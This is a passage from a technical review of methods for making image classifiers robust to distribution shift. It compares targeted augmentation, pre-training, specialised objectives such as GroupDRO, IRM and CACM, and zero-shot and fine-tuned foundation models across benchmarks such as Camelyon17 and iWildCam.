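Wiles and colleagues argue that augmentation helps when it imitates an attribute that varies in the data. Otherwise, they suggest, the model may waste capacity learning to ignore changes that never occur. Random colour changes were essential on Shapes3D, where object colour is the attribute that shifts, but they hurt performance on Camelyon17. Wiles and colleagues also tested the RandAugment operations one at a time under unseen data shift, and none helped reliably. For instance, inverting colours improved accuracy on dSprites and Shapes3D but reduced it on SmallNORB and iWildCam.

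This condition makes the controlled results look less general. Six of the 15 attributes that Jeon and colleagues shift are object colour, background colour or object size, the same properties that colour and crop augmentations alter. Jeon and colleagues worried about this kind of overlap when they used image corruptions as attributes, and it probably favours augmentation in their main tests too.

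Colour changes may hurt on Camelyon17 because of how they alter the colours, even though hospitals differ mainly in how they stain their slides. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) varied only the intensity of the two dyes that pathologists use. Accuracy at the unseen hospital rose to 90.5%, against 75.3% for the best competing method.

Gao and colleagues start their theory from the observation that some features of a domain are useful. In a camera-trap photograph, the type of habitat helps identify the species, since elephants don't live in Guatemalan forests, but the exact arrangement of trees doesn't help. A **targeted augmentation** randomises the misleading features of a domain and keeps the useful ones. They analyse a linear model with D training domains and p features that vary between domains, where D is smaller than p, and ask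 how much worse it does on new domains than the best possible model.

- Without augmentation, the extra error is at least C × (1 − D/p), where C depends on how much the useful features matter.
- Generic augmentation, which varies only features unrelated to the domain, has the same lower limit, even with unlimited images from each domain.
- An augmentation that randomises all domain features has an extra error of exactly C, however many domains there are, because the model can no longer use habitat.
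- With a targeted augmentation, the extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log D)/D once there are enough domains.

In their simulations, 5 domain features are useful and 500 are misleading. With 100 training domains, the lower limit without augmentation is 1 − 100/505, or 80% of C. More images from the same domains would not lower it. Generic augmentation helped in simulations with few images, which is consistent with its success on Jeon and colleagues' small source sets. Standard operations may still help with new domains, because an operation that happens to change a misleading feature, such as the colour of a drawn shape, counts as targeted in this scheme.

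On iWildCam, Gao and colleagues cut out the animals and pasted them onto other backgrounds, which breaks the link between animal and place much as recolouring breaks the link between shape and colour. Macro F1 on new cameras rose from 30.2 to 34.7 with any background, and to 36.5 when backgrounds came only from cameras that had also photographed that species. Most of the gain therefore came from breaking the link, and matching the habitat added 1.8 points. In a similar test with bird calls, keeping the recordings within one region added 4.1 points. RandAugment also did well on iWildCam and Camelyon17, though less well than the targeted methods.

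Targeted augmentation requires someone to know which features mislead, and the iWildCam version also needs an outline of every animal, so it loses much of the appeal of broad augmentation. Large-scale pre-training can also achieve more by itself. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP (continued its training on the source data) without targeted augmentation, it reached 96.0% on Camelyon17 and 43.5 on iWildCam. Adding targeted augmentation raised the scores to 97.1% and 45.5.

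### Which failures pre-training can fix

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, propose as a rule of thumb that pre-training helps a model extrapolate to inputs unlike any in the source data but does not correct biases within that data. By this rule, pre-training should help with unseen data shift and do little about spurious correlation or low-data drift.

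They derive the rule from logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per input feature. If the source data never vary in some direction, training leaves the weights in that direction alone. The final weights are

ŵ = w\* + (the part of the starting weights at right angles to the source data),

where w\* depends only on the source data. On inputs that resemble the source data, the starting point makes no difference. On inputs with something new in them, such as a purple background, the starting weights matter, and pre-training can supply better ones. Under a spurious correlation with a few exceptions, colour and shape both vary in the source data, so the data fix both weights and pre-training cannot change them.

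Deep networks may not follow this rule, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it on altered versions of ImageNet. On a plot of target accuracy against source accuracy, networks trained from scratch usually fall on a line. The researchers measured how far above this line a model lies, which is called its **effective robustness**. This excludes the gain expected from higher source accuracy alone. Pre-trained models had almost no effective robustness when a colour tint was correlated with the class only in the source data, or when the class frequencies changed. They had substantial effective robustness when the target images had a new tint or were upside down.

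Results on natural shifts were similar. On ImageNet-V2, a newer test set that looks much like ImageNet, the best of 55 pre-trained models was only 1.8 points above the line, although the largest had a billion weights and was trained on two billion captioned images. On sketches of the same classes, some models were far above the line.

Jeon and colleagues, by contrast, report that pre-training helps under every shift, including spurious correlation. The two findings are compatible, because Jeon and colleagues measure plain accuracy, which also rises when a model is better in general. Their source sets also contain very few exceptions to the correlation. The Shapes3D set has 65 images, so if 1% are exceptions, that is about one image, and a rare pairing of shape and colour is almost as new to the model as one missing from the set. Their results do show the weakness that the rule predicts. Most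 pre-trained methods beat the zero-shot foundation models under low-data drift, unseen data shift and the two combined, but most fell behind those models whenever there was a spurious correlation.

The rule implies that a small unbiased dataset can be better for fine-tuning than a large biased one. In the full CelebA data, 24% of the women are blond and only 2% of the men, so a model can learn to use gender to predict hair colour. Fine-tuning CLIP on all of it gave very little effective robustness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues then took 32 pictures of women, edited a copy of each to have the opposite hair colour, and fine-tuned CLIP on the resulting 64 images. This model had high accuracy, and high effective robustness on the group where it did worst. Networks trained from scratch on such edited pairs needed many more images to reach comparable accuracy.

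They also tested the rule on fMoW, where the target images are newer and some regions have few training images. They combined pre-training with a second remedy, which retrains only the network's last layer on data with equal numbers from each group. Each remedy alone gave some effective robustness, and the combination gave more. The two remedies mostly corrected errors on different images, and the combined model got most of both sets right.

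## The view that the training method must match the shift

The result on the satellite images fits the view that each kind of shift needs its own training method. Researchers have designed dozens of methods on that assumption. Kaur and colleagues go further and argue that no method built on one fixed rule can work for every shift. If they are right, practitioners have to find out why an attribute is correlated with the label before they choose a training method.

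### What the specialised methods optimise

Many of these methods need source data that is already divided into groups or domains. Let R_d(f) be the average error of model f on domain d. ERM pools the domains, so a model can have a low overall error even when R_d(f) is large for a small domain.

**GroupDRO** (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the error on the worst group instead:

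minimise over f: the largest R_d(f) among all groups d.

GroupDRO raises the weight of groups with large errors during training. A group can be a domain or a combination of label and attribute, such as waterbirds on land. If red objects make up 2% of the source images, they get 2% of the weight under ERM but can get most of it under GroupDRO while the model does worst on them. Reweighting can't help a group with no images, so the method suits low-data drift better than unseen data shift.

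**IRM** (invariant risk minimisation) treats the model as two parts. A feature extractor φ turns the image into a list of numbers, called features, and a classifier w turns the features into an answer. The aim is to

minimise Σ R_d(w∘φ), provided that w is the best classifier for φ in every domain.

In the coloured digits, colour matches the label for 90% of one training domain and 80% of the other. A classifier that uses only colour should be 90% confident in the first and 80% in the second, so no single colour-only classifier is best in both, and colour fails the test. If the figure were 90% in both domains, colour would pass, even if the link vanished in the target data. **VREx**, which has a similar aim, adds to the total error a penalty that grows with the variance of R_d across domains.

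**MMD**, **CORAL** and **DANN** are designed to make image features have the same distribution in every domain. CORAL matches the features' averages and covariances. MMD minimizes the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that can also detect other differences. DANN trains a second network to predict the domain from the features, and trains the feature extractor to make those predictions less accurate.

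Matching features can make a model worse when label frequencies differ between data sources. If 60% of one hospital's patches contain tumour and only 20% of another's do, features that identify tumours well must look different at the two hospitals, and these methods penalise that difference. The label-conditional versions, **C-MMD** and **CDANN**, avoid this by matching features separately for tumour patches and healthy patches.

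Kaur and colleagues write these aims as independence constraints. In the table, E is the domain, Y is the label, and ⊥ means that neither side carries information about the other.

| Methods | Constraint | In words |
|---|---|---|
| MMD, CORAL, DANN | φ ⊥ E | the features don't reveal the domain |
| C-MMD, CDANN | φ ⊥ E, given Y | among images with the same label, the features don't reveal the domain |
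| IRM, VREx | Y ⊥ E, given φ | once the features are known, the domain adds nothing about the label |

Other methods don't use such constraints. SagNet ignores an image's style, meaning its colours and textures. L2D trains a second network to restyle the source images, so nobody has to choose the alterations by hand. PnD finds shortcuts with a loss function that favours whatever a network learns most easily, and then trains the classifier not to rely on them. The OccamNets architecture favours simple solutions, for instance by making a prediction from an early layer when that is enough.

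### How they did in the concurrent-shift tests

The table gives Jeon and colleagues' average accuracies for the four specialised families. The plain network is ResNet18 on the controlled data and ResNet50 on the natural data. Memory use again suggests that most of the specialised methods also ran on ResNet50 for the natural data.

| | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, pre-trained | Natural, from scratch | Natural, pre-trained |
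|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 62.4 | 81.5 | 52.6 | 67.8 |
| De-biasing | 64.7 | 77.8 | 47.9 | 61.5 |
| Worst-case generalisation | 61.6 | 78.5 | 44.3 | 63.3 |
| Single domain generalisation | 63.2 | 80.7 | 53.4 | 67.8 |
| Out-of-distribution generalisation | 60.5 | 81.0 | 47.6 | 63.9 |

After pre-training, no family does better on average than a plain network. Jeon and colleagues conclude that these algorithms bring limited gains, with L2D, PnD and OccamNets as exceptions. When trained from scratch on the controlled data, PnD gained 5.7 points over ResNet18, L2D gained 4.0 and OccamNets gained about 2.5. But with pre-training, PnD and OccamNets fell almost 4 points below the plain network, and only L2D stayed ahead, by 1.1 points. PnD and OccamNets both change the network's architecture, so ImageNet weights may suit them less well. On iWildCam, PnD also needed more than five times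 as much memory as ResNet50, and OccamNets took two and a half times as long per pass through the data.

The most striking exception is L2D on Camelyon17, the tumour dataset. It reached 86.3% from scratch and 94.9% with pre-training, compared with 75.9% and 86.8% for ResNet50. No other method trained from ImageNet weights came within three points of it. L2D varies the style of images, much as staining varies between hospitals, so it seems to have done well because it happened to match the shift. On the camera-trap and satellite images, it scored 2.7 and 4.1 points below ResNet50. Matching the shift doesn't fully explain the Camelyon17 result, though, because SagNet also targets style and reached only 81.1% there.

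Like L2D, ADA alters training images, in its case by adding adversarial noise. It was steadier and beat the pre-trained ResNet50 on all three natural datasets, by 3.2, 0.7 and 2.0 points. IRM did much worse, scoring 30.9% on the satellite images against 49.8% for ResNet50.

The controlled tests may understate how well some of these methods can work. GroupDRO and de-biasing methods need examples that break the spurious correlation, and the smallest source sets contain about one such example. IRM needs domains in which the correlation has different strengths, and Jeon and colleagues don't describe how they divided the controlled source data into domains. A poor score for IRM is therefore weak evidence about how well it could perform with informative domains.

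### DomainBed and later comparisons

Doubts about specialised methods go back to *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a test suite with nine training methods and seven image datasets, and trained 45,900 networks on it. Earlier researchers had used different networks and often didn't report how they chose their settings. DomainBed gave each method the same kind of network and the same tuning budget of 20 random trials, and well-tuned ERM performed as well as the best specialised methods.

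Their ERM also beat the best published results on four datasets, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. On PACS, which covers art, cartoons, photographs and sketches, it averaged 85.7% against 84.5%. This comparison is weaker evidence, because they trained with augmentation and used ResNet50 on the three datasets of photographs and drawings, where most earlier work had used the smaller ResNet18. The comparison within DomainBed doesn't have this problem, but it covers only methods that existed by 2020.

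Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, ran a similar test on newer methods for data that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks to compare ERM with eight specialised methods on action recognition, motor fault diagnosis and sentiment analysis. They conclude that the specialised methods offer only marginal gains and that none is consistently the best. MBCD, for example, was best on kitchen videos with sound but last on motor faults, below ERM.

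Dong and colleagues report results that are somewhat more favourable to specialised methods. They give ten average accuracies for models trained on several domains: four combinations of inputs on each of two video datasets, plus motor faults and sentiment. A method called MOOSA beat ERM in all ten, by 3.5 points on average. The gain was smallest for sentiment (66.6% against 65.6%) and largest for motor faults (78.2% against 69.9%). Two other methods also beat ERM every time. One of them, JAT, learns features that don't reveal the domain, as DANN does, and gained 1.9 points on average. So a specialised method can be a reasonable default even if it is rarely the best one. But none comes close to solving the problem. On one of the video datasets, MOOSA reached 71.0%, while a model trained on the target domain itself reached 92.8%.

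The specialised methods did worse than standard ones on tabular data. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) used eight datasets, covering subjects such as income, diabetes and hospital readmission. In new domains, XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, averaged 77.0% and an ordinary neural network 73.3%. Among the specialised methods, GroupDRO averaged 72.3%, IRM 64.9% and VREx 63.1%. Each figure is averaged over five random choices of settings, which lowers the scores of methods that need careful tuning. IRM and VREx also trailed the ordinary network by more than 12 points on new data from the training domains, which suggests that they often failed to learn the task at all.

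### Why one constraint may not fit every shift

Kaur and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results that doesn't depend on tuning. It has four premises:

1. Some features of the input, written X_c, cause the label, and the probability of each label given X_c is the same in every domain. In the digit tests, X_c is the shape of the digit.
2. Attributes such as colour affect the image but don't cause the label. How they relate to the label can change from one domain to another.
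3. The goal is a model with the same, lowest possible error in every domain. If its features violate an independence that X_c satisfies, then some permitted shift will change its error.
4. Which independences X_c satisfies depends on why the attribute and the label go together.

Kaur and colleagues distinguish four relations between an attribute and the label. The last two columns show whether X_c is independent of the attribute, first across all images and then among images with the same label.

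| Relation | Example | Across all images | Within a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent: the attribute is unrelated to the label | slide staining in Camelyon17 | yes | yes |
| Causal: the label influences the attribute | background in Waterbirds | no | yes |
| Confounded: both have a common cause | world region in the satellite data | yes | no |
| Selected: label and attribute together decide which examples enter the dataset | shapes picked by colour | no | yes |

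The causal case is easiest to see in Waterbirds, where each background was chosen to suit the bird. If waterbirds and landbirds are equally common and 95% of each appear on their usual background, then 95% of the birds on water have a waterbird's body, compared with 5% of those on land. A method that makes the features look the same on water and on land must therefore discard information about the body, which the model needs. Among waterbirds alone, the body looks the same on either background, so a method that matches features only within each label doesn't have to discard that information.

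Suppose posture is the confounded attribute in a set of chest scans. A doctor labels a scan "needs treatment" if it shows a lesion or the patient is frail, and frail patients lie down for the scan while others stand. Half of all patients have a lesion and half are frail, independently of each other. Lesions are then equally common in both postures, so features that encode lesions satisfy the constraint across all images. But among patients who need treatment, everyone standing has a lesion, since they are not frail and the label requires one or the other, while only half of those lying down have one. A label-conditional method would penalise the features for encoding this difference.

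If a dataset has both kinds of attribute, a method has to compare images within each label for one attribute and across the whole dataset for the other. Kaur and colleagues prove more generally that no single independence constraint is valid for all four relations. This holds even when only one attribute shifts, because whoever trains the model has to choose a constraint without knowing which relation will apply.

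The constraints in the table also assume that X_c has the same distribution in every domain. Where the distribution differs, as with the toy images, the comparison must also be within a single domain.

### Choosing a constraint for each attribute

Kaur and colleagues turn this into a training method, Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM). The user states how each attribute relates to the label, and CACM looks up the matching constraint. It then trains the model on

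average error + Σ λ_A × penalty_A,

with one penalty for each attribute A and a weight λ_A that sets its strength. The penalty measures how far the features break the constraint, using the maximum mean discrepancy. For two sets of features P and Q, the squared discrepancy is

average similarity within P + average similarity within Q − 2 × average similarity between P and Q,

where the similarity of two points falls from 1 towards 0 as they move apart. If P and Q have the same distribution, the terms cancel. On the digits, colour is a causal attribute, so CACM compares the features of differently coloured digits that share a label and a domain. Rotation is independent of the label, so CACM compares the features of whole domains.

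The table compares CACM's accuracy with the best of 15 other methods on each test, including ERM. The scores for birds are worst-group accuracies.

| Data | What shifts | CACM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | colour | 70.4 | 50.0 |
| Digits | rotation | 62.4 | 62.5 |
| Digits | colour and rotation | 54.1 | 49.3 |
| Toys | lighting | 85.4 | 66.7 |
| Toys | viewing direction | 80.5 | 80.4 |
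| Toys | lighting and viewing direction | 69.6 | 64.2 |
| Birds | background | 84.5 | 78.5 |
| Birds | background and weather | 70.5 | 64.7 |

CACM leads by about five or six points in all three tests with two shifts, but on the digits its accuracy is only 54.1%, much closer to guessing than to the 75% ceiling. It does far better when only colour shifts. Using the right constraint for each shift separately is evidently not enough to handle both at once.

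Some of CACM's lead comes from extra information, because on the digits and toys only CACM received the colour or lighting of each training image. The original bird test is fairer, since every method received the backgrounds, and CACM still led by 6 points. For the birds with two shifts, Kaur and colleagues also gave the other methods domains based on both background and weather. The best of them reached 57.7%, so attribute labels alone did not close the gap.

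An experiment on the toys with shifting lighting measures how much the labels help separately from how much the right constraint helps. Every version of the penalty compares features under different lighting, but each holds different things fixed.

| Held fixed in the comparison | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| nothing | 72.7 |
| domain | 76.2 |
| label | 79.7 |
| label and domain (the correct constraint) | 85.4 |

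Even the least suitable penalty beat the best method without lighting labels, which scored 66.7%, so using the labels added at least 6 points here. The correct constraint added another 12.7 points. The constraint that scored 79.7% differs from the correct one only in ignoring the domain. On the digits, where the domains don't differ in this way, ignoring the domain lowered accuracy by less than a point. Holding only the domain fixed also made accuracy sensitive to the penalty's weight. It fell below 40% as Kaur and colleagues increased the weight, while the correct constraint gave steady results.

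When both lighting and viewing direction shifted, CACM's accuracy fell from 69.6% to 65.1% if it was made to treat each attribute as if it had the other's relation to the label. The drop was about twice its standard error.

The viewing-direction test gives the theory less support. In this test, MMD, CORAL and DANN apply the same constraint as CACM and have the same information, yet they scored between 76.7% and 78.6%, no better than ERM. CACM's 80.5% must come from something other than its choice of constraint, perhaps from how it applies the penalty, which could also explain part of its lead when two attributes shift. The rotation test also gives little support, since nearly every method scored within two points of the others. Almost all the evidence that the right constraint helps comes from attributes that are correlated with the label.

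### How far the theorem reaches

Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints are necessary but not sufficient. A model that assigns identical features to every image satisfies all of them but is useless. A model can also satisfy the constraints for colour and lighting while relying on an attribute that nobody recorded.

Using CACM also takes knowledge that people often lack. It requires attribute labels for the training images, though not for the target images. A statistical test can show whether an attribute is independent of the label, but in general you can't tell from the data whether a correlated attribute is causal, confounded or selected. For the satellite images, Kaur and colleagues reason that region is confounded because some kinds of site are over-represented in regions where images are easy to collect. They did not test CACM on those images or on any other natural shift.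 In all their experiments, the relation was known because somebody had constructed it. They tested confounded and selected attributes only in small simulations, and the predicted constraint did better in each one.

The theorem also depends on premise 1, that features cause labels. This fits the imaginary doctor, who decides on treatment after looking at the scan. In many image tasks, though, the label causes the features. An animal's species determines how it looks, and a tumour changes the appearance of tissue. Kaur and colleagues show in an appendix that confounded attributes then require a comparison within labels, just as causal and selected ones do. One constraint is therefore valid for all four relations, provided the comparison also stays within domains where necessary. The impossibility result no longer holds for this large class of problems, and a fixed label-conditional method could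 in principle be right for all of them, although it would still need labels for the attributes that shift.

Kaur and colleagues list IRM's constraint among those the theorem rules out, but their proof only compares constraints between X_c and an attribute. IRM requires that the domain give no further information about the label once the features are known, and premise 1 already guarantees this for X_c. The constraint therefore seems valid under all four relations, and IRM's weak results need another explanation. With two training domains, for example, the constraint may be too weak to exclude every misleading feature, or training may fail to enforce it.

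The theorem does not cover augmentation or pre-training because neither imposes an independence constraint. Randomly recolouring every image breaks the link between colour and label, whatever its cause, which is a reason to prefer augmentation when someone can alter the attribute directly.

Finally, the theorem shows that every fixed constraint fails on some dataset, but not how common such datasets are. A method whose constraint is wrong for a few datasets could still have the best average performance, so the theorem alone can't explain why ERM does so well in broad comparisons.

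### Hidden causes and useful shortcuts

Reddy and colleagues challenge the premise that the label has a fixed relation to some set of observable features. They argue that an unrecorded cause often influences both the inputs and the label, and that its distribution changes between domains. State policy, for instance, may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. For a model given only the household's details, the relation between inputs and label then differs from state to state.

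In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, the outcome rises with the input within every domain, but a straight line through the pooled data slopes downwards. This is Simpson's paradox, and IRM, VREx and GroupDRO all learned the downward slope. When the researchers also gave the model summary statistics for each domain, such as the mean and spread of the input, it recovered the upward slope. They conclude that models should learn relations specific to each domain and use any variable that carries information about the hidden cause. DANN's objective conflicts with this advice because it removes domain information from the features.

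The simulation shows that the problem can occur, but the evidence that it explains the results on real tables is weaker. Reddy and colleagues find that accuracy rises with a quantity that combines how much the features reveal about the label within each domain and how much of that the prediction leaves unused. By their own theory, this quantity equals the information the prediction carries about the label, so a correlation with accuracy is almost guaranteed. They also estimate how much the relation between inputs and label changes across domains, and the estimate is above 1.8 on seven of the eight datasets. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, so these estimates can't be correct measures of the change.

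Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, give a cleaner account of when a spurious feature is worth keeping. In their example, the outcome is

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise,

where C₁ is a cause that nobody observes. The model can use C₂ and also X = C₁ − C₂ + noise. X doesn't cause Y, but it carries information about C₁, so it can stand in for it. All the causes and noise terms have mean 0 and variance 1.

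If a model uses only C₂, its mean squared error is 2, because it misses C₁ entirely. Adding X lets it estimate C₁ and reduces the error to 1.5. Suppose we train both models on these data and then apply a shift:

- If the mean of C₁ moves by m, the errors become 2 + m² without X and 1.5 + m²/4 with it. X is now more useful than before.
- If X becomes noisier, with extra variance v, the errors are 2 without X and 1.5 + v/4 with it. X does harm once v exceeds 2.

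Two shifts together can therefore call for a different choice from either one alone. When both occur, X is worth keeping as long as v is less than 2 + 3m². If v is 4 and C₁ hasn't moved, the model should drop X. If C₁ has also moved by 2, the threshold rises to 14 and the model should keep X, so a method that detected the noisy measurement but missed the shift in C₁ would wrongly drop it.

Methods that look for invariant relations do badly in this example. When the mean of C₁ differs between training domains, no set of observed variables has a fixed relation to Y, so such a method may use none of them. Zuo and Wang report that this happened to an invariance-based method on real bike-sharing data.

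Their own method trains a separate model for each candidate set of variables and learns, from many training domains, which set to use. It bases the choice on unlabelled target data, where extra noise in X, for example, raises the variance of X but not of C₂. This matches the method to the shift automatically, but it requires a batch of target data and training domains in which the stand-in sometimes failed. It also can't help when two shifts change the inputs in the same way but require opposite choices. In simulations and two applications, the method did better than any fixed choice of variables, though the gains on census income data were small.

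## The view that foundation models make the problem smaller

Specialised training methods try to learn something reliable from source data that may be biased or incomplete. Zero-shot inference uses a foundation model without training it on that data, so the model can't pick up misleading correlations from it. The hundreds of millions of web images used to train a foundation model probably include birds both on land and on water, and objects in every common colour, so fewer attribute values should be rare or new to the model. If both points hold, a single model could handle many combinations of shifts without attribute labels, a diagnosis of the shift or further training.

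### How a foundation model classifies an image

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for a piece of text. OpenAI trained them together on about 400 million captioned images, so that each image's embedding ended up close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions.

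To classify a dSprites figure, the user writes a short text for each label, such as "a photo of a square". CLIP computes the similarity s between the image's embedding and the embedding of each text (the cosine of the angle between them) and picks the label with the highest similarity. It can also give a confidence for each label l:

confidence in l = exp(s_l / τ) / Σ exp(s_k / τ), summed over all labels k,

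where a smaller constant τ makes the confidences more extreme. The texts mention only shapes. Colour affects the answer only if it moves the image's embedding closer to one text than to another.

A vision-language model such as LLaVA-1.5 or GPT-4o produces text instead. It converts the image into vectors that its language model can process alongside words, then generates a reply to a question about the image. Jeon and colleagues' prompts list the possible labels and ask for only the name of the right one. For the camera-trap data, the list has 182 classes.

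### What a zero-shot score measures

On each controlled dataset, the tests differ only in their source data. A zero-shot model does not use these data, so its answers and accuracy are the same under every shift. But the main chart in Jeon and colleagues' paper shows each method's lead over a plain ResNet18, so a zero-shot model's lead changes whenever ResNet18's accuracy does. If a zero-shot model scored 82%, for example, and ResNet18 scored 85% under low-data drift and 45% under a spurious correlation, the zero-shot model would be 3 points behind in the first test and 37 points ahead in the second.

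This is an advantage for someone with badly biased source data. But the score measures how familiar the model is with the images and labels, not how well it resists a particular shift. For example, a foundation model could recognise hearts more easily when they are red, which would lower its score by the same amount in every test. Comparing its accuracy on red and blue hearts would reveal the weakness, but an average over the whole target set hides it.

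The same pattern appears in natural data from camera traps. *AutoFT* (2024), a study of fine-tuning methods, reports that zero-shot CLIP has a macro F1 score of 8.7 at the cameras in the iWildCam training set and 11.0 at new ones. All the cameras are new to CLIP, so its score doesn't drop at the ones outside the training set, but both scores are too low for the model to be of much use.

### Strong results on simple images, weak ones on specialised images

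The table gives Jeon and colleagues' zero-shot accuracies, with the best prompt for each model and dataset, next to those of a trained ResNet50.

| | Controlled data (average) | iWildCam | fMoW | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-base | 78.9 | 14.0 | 13.3 | 50.0 |
| CLIP-large | 86.2 | 13.7 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 71.0 | 1.9 | 18.2 | 68.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 88.2 | 4.6 | 16.3 | 51.1 |
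| Phi-3.5-vision | 85.6 | 9.9 | 10.9 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83.6 | 43.4 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.6 | 51.8 | 25.6 | 58.1 |
| Average of the seven | 82.3 | 19.9 | 18.2 | 58.4 |
| ResNet50, from scratch | 60.1 | 53.4 | 28.6 | 75.9 |
| ResNet50, pre-trained | 82.6 | 66.8 | 49.8 | 86.8 |

On the controlled data, the foundation models average 82.3%, about the same as a pre-trained ResNet50. LLaVA-1.5 and CLIP-large beat every trained method. On the natural datasets, the foundation models average 32.2%, less than half the pre-trained ResNet50's 67.8%. LLaVA-1.5 and both versions of CLIP are at chance (50%) on Camelyon17.

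GPT-4o does better than the average suggests. Without training on either task, it came within about three points of a ResNet50 trained from scratch on the camera-trap and satellite images. CLIP-base, from 2021, was almost 40 points behind on the camera traps, so newer models had closed much of that gap by 2024.

Some of the failures probably have little to do with vision. LLaVA-1.5 processes images with a version of CLIP-large's image network, yet it scored 4.6% on the camera traps against CLIP-large's 13.7%. The image network evidently captures more about the animals than LLaVA-1.5's answers showed when it had to choose from a long list of names. On the clothing photographs in DeepFashion, GPT-4o mini scored exactly 50% at deciding whether a person was wearing a dress, while LLaVA-1.5 reached 91%. GPT-4o mini can presumably recognise a dress, but it probably applied a different definition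 from the dataset, whose dress category comes from a label for mini-length clothes. A trained network learns such conventions from the source data, whereas a zero-shot model has only the prompt.

### How much depends on the wording

The wording of the prompt can matter more than the choice of training method. Jeon and colleagues tried three prompts with each vision-language model. LLaVA-1.5 identified dSprites shapes correctly 49.0% of the time when asked to classify "the image", 72.7% when asked for the label that best described the image, and 86.4% when asked to classify "the object in the image".

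No prompt was best on every dataset. The phrase that greatly improved LLaVA-1.5's results on dSprites made them slightly worse on SmallNORB's toys. Phi-3.5-vision got 82.5% on DeepFashion with a general prompt and 53.8% with the one written for that dataset. Choosing the best prompt after seeing the test scores raised the vision-language models' average on the controlled data to 82.3%, from the 77.6% they would have got by using the first general prompt throughout.

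GPT-4o's accuracy depended much less on the prompt. Across the three prompts, it varied by 11 points on CelebA but by less than two on every other dataset, and not at all on dSprites. Extreme sensitivity to wording may therefore be mainly a weakness of the older and smaller models.

### What the training data already contained

CLIP became known for working on sketches and paintings, which are difficult for networks trained on photographs. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, asked whether CLIP had learned to generalise to these styles or had simply trained on them. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand and used most of them to train a classifier that separates photographs from "renditions", such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They applied it to LAION-200M, a collection of about 200 million captioned web images that researchers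 can use to train their own versions of CLIP. At least 7.9% of the images, or about 16 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% in ImageNet.

They then trained CLIP from scratch on 57-million-image sets that contained different numbers of renditions. The table gives average accuracies on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong style.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
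|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0 | 39.6 |

CLIP loses more than half its accuracy on renditions when its training data contains none. The ratio of the photographs-only model's accuracy on renditions to that of a model trained on random web images stayed about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs did not close the gap. Photographs did help a little, since a model trained on many of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

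An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), seemed to suggest otherwise. It found that CLIP lost little accuracy when the training images most similar to the test images were removed. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were still renditions. CLIP needs training images in the same style as the test images, though not near-copies of them.

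A new image style is therefore not unseen for CLIP in the way it would be for a network trained only on photographs. This supports the claim that broad data make shifts less common, but it also means that the benefit should stop for kinds of images that are rare on the web. CLIP was unusually robust on everyday objects, but on satellite images it was no more robust than other models with the same source accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) suggests that this may be because the web has few such images. The weak zero-shot results on tumour slides fit the same explanation.

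### What fine-tuning gains and what it brings back

The obvious remedy for unfamiliar images is to train the foundation model on some of them. Jeon and colleagues do this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. A weight matrix W becomes

W + BA,

where B has only r columns and A has only r rows. If W is 1,000 by 1,000 and r is 8, then B and A together contain 16,000 numbers, while W contains a million. Jeon and colleagues set r to 128 for LLaVA-1.5, 64 for Phi-3.5-vision and 8 for InstructBLIP. The table gives accuracies before and after fine-tuning.

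| | iWildCam | fMoW | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.6 → 91.1 | 16.3 → 72.7 | 51.1 → 95.3 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 9.9 → 91.2 | 10.9 → 77.0 | 66.7 → 93.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 1.9 → 12.1 | 18.2 → 41.2 | 68.0 → 99.9 |

At face value, LLaVA-1.5 and Phi-3.5-vision beat the best trained method in the paper by about 20 points on the camera traps and by even more on the satellite images. The public *WILDS* leaderboard can't confirm this, because it ranks models by macro F1 on the camera traps (iWildCam) and by accuracy in the worst region on the satellite images (fMoW). *AutoFT* beat all earlier entries with a macro F1 of 52.0% and a worst-region accuracy of 51.8%. Macro F1 is usually far below accuracy on the camera traps, as it was for Koh and colleagues' baseline. LLaVA-1.5 could therefore be much better than the leaderboard's best model, or no better on rare species.

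The 91.1% is also suspiciously high, since Koh and colleagues' model reached only 75.7% at the cameras it had trained on. According to a table in the paper, one pass through the iWildCam training data took 308 seconds for LLaVA-1.5 and 1,275 seconds for ResNet18. LLaVA-1.5 ran on two processors instead of one, but it has several hundred times as many weights, so it almost certainly trained on only part of the data. If the test also used only part of the data, the score isn't comparable even with others in the same paper. InstructBLIP's results are another reason for caution, because they are very poor on the camera traps and almost perfect on the tumour slides.

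On Camelyon17, researchers generally report plain accuracy, so results are easier to compare. LLaVA-1.5 reached 95.3%, barely more than the 94.9% that a much smaller model reached with L2D, which varies image style and happened to match the shift. Gao and colleagues got 96.0% by fine-tuning CLIP.

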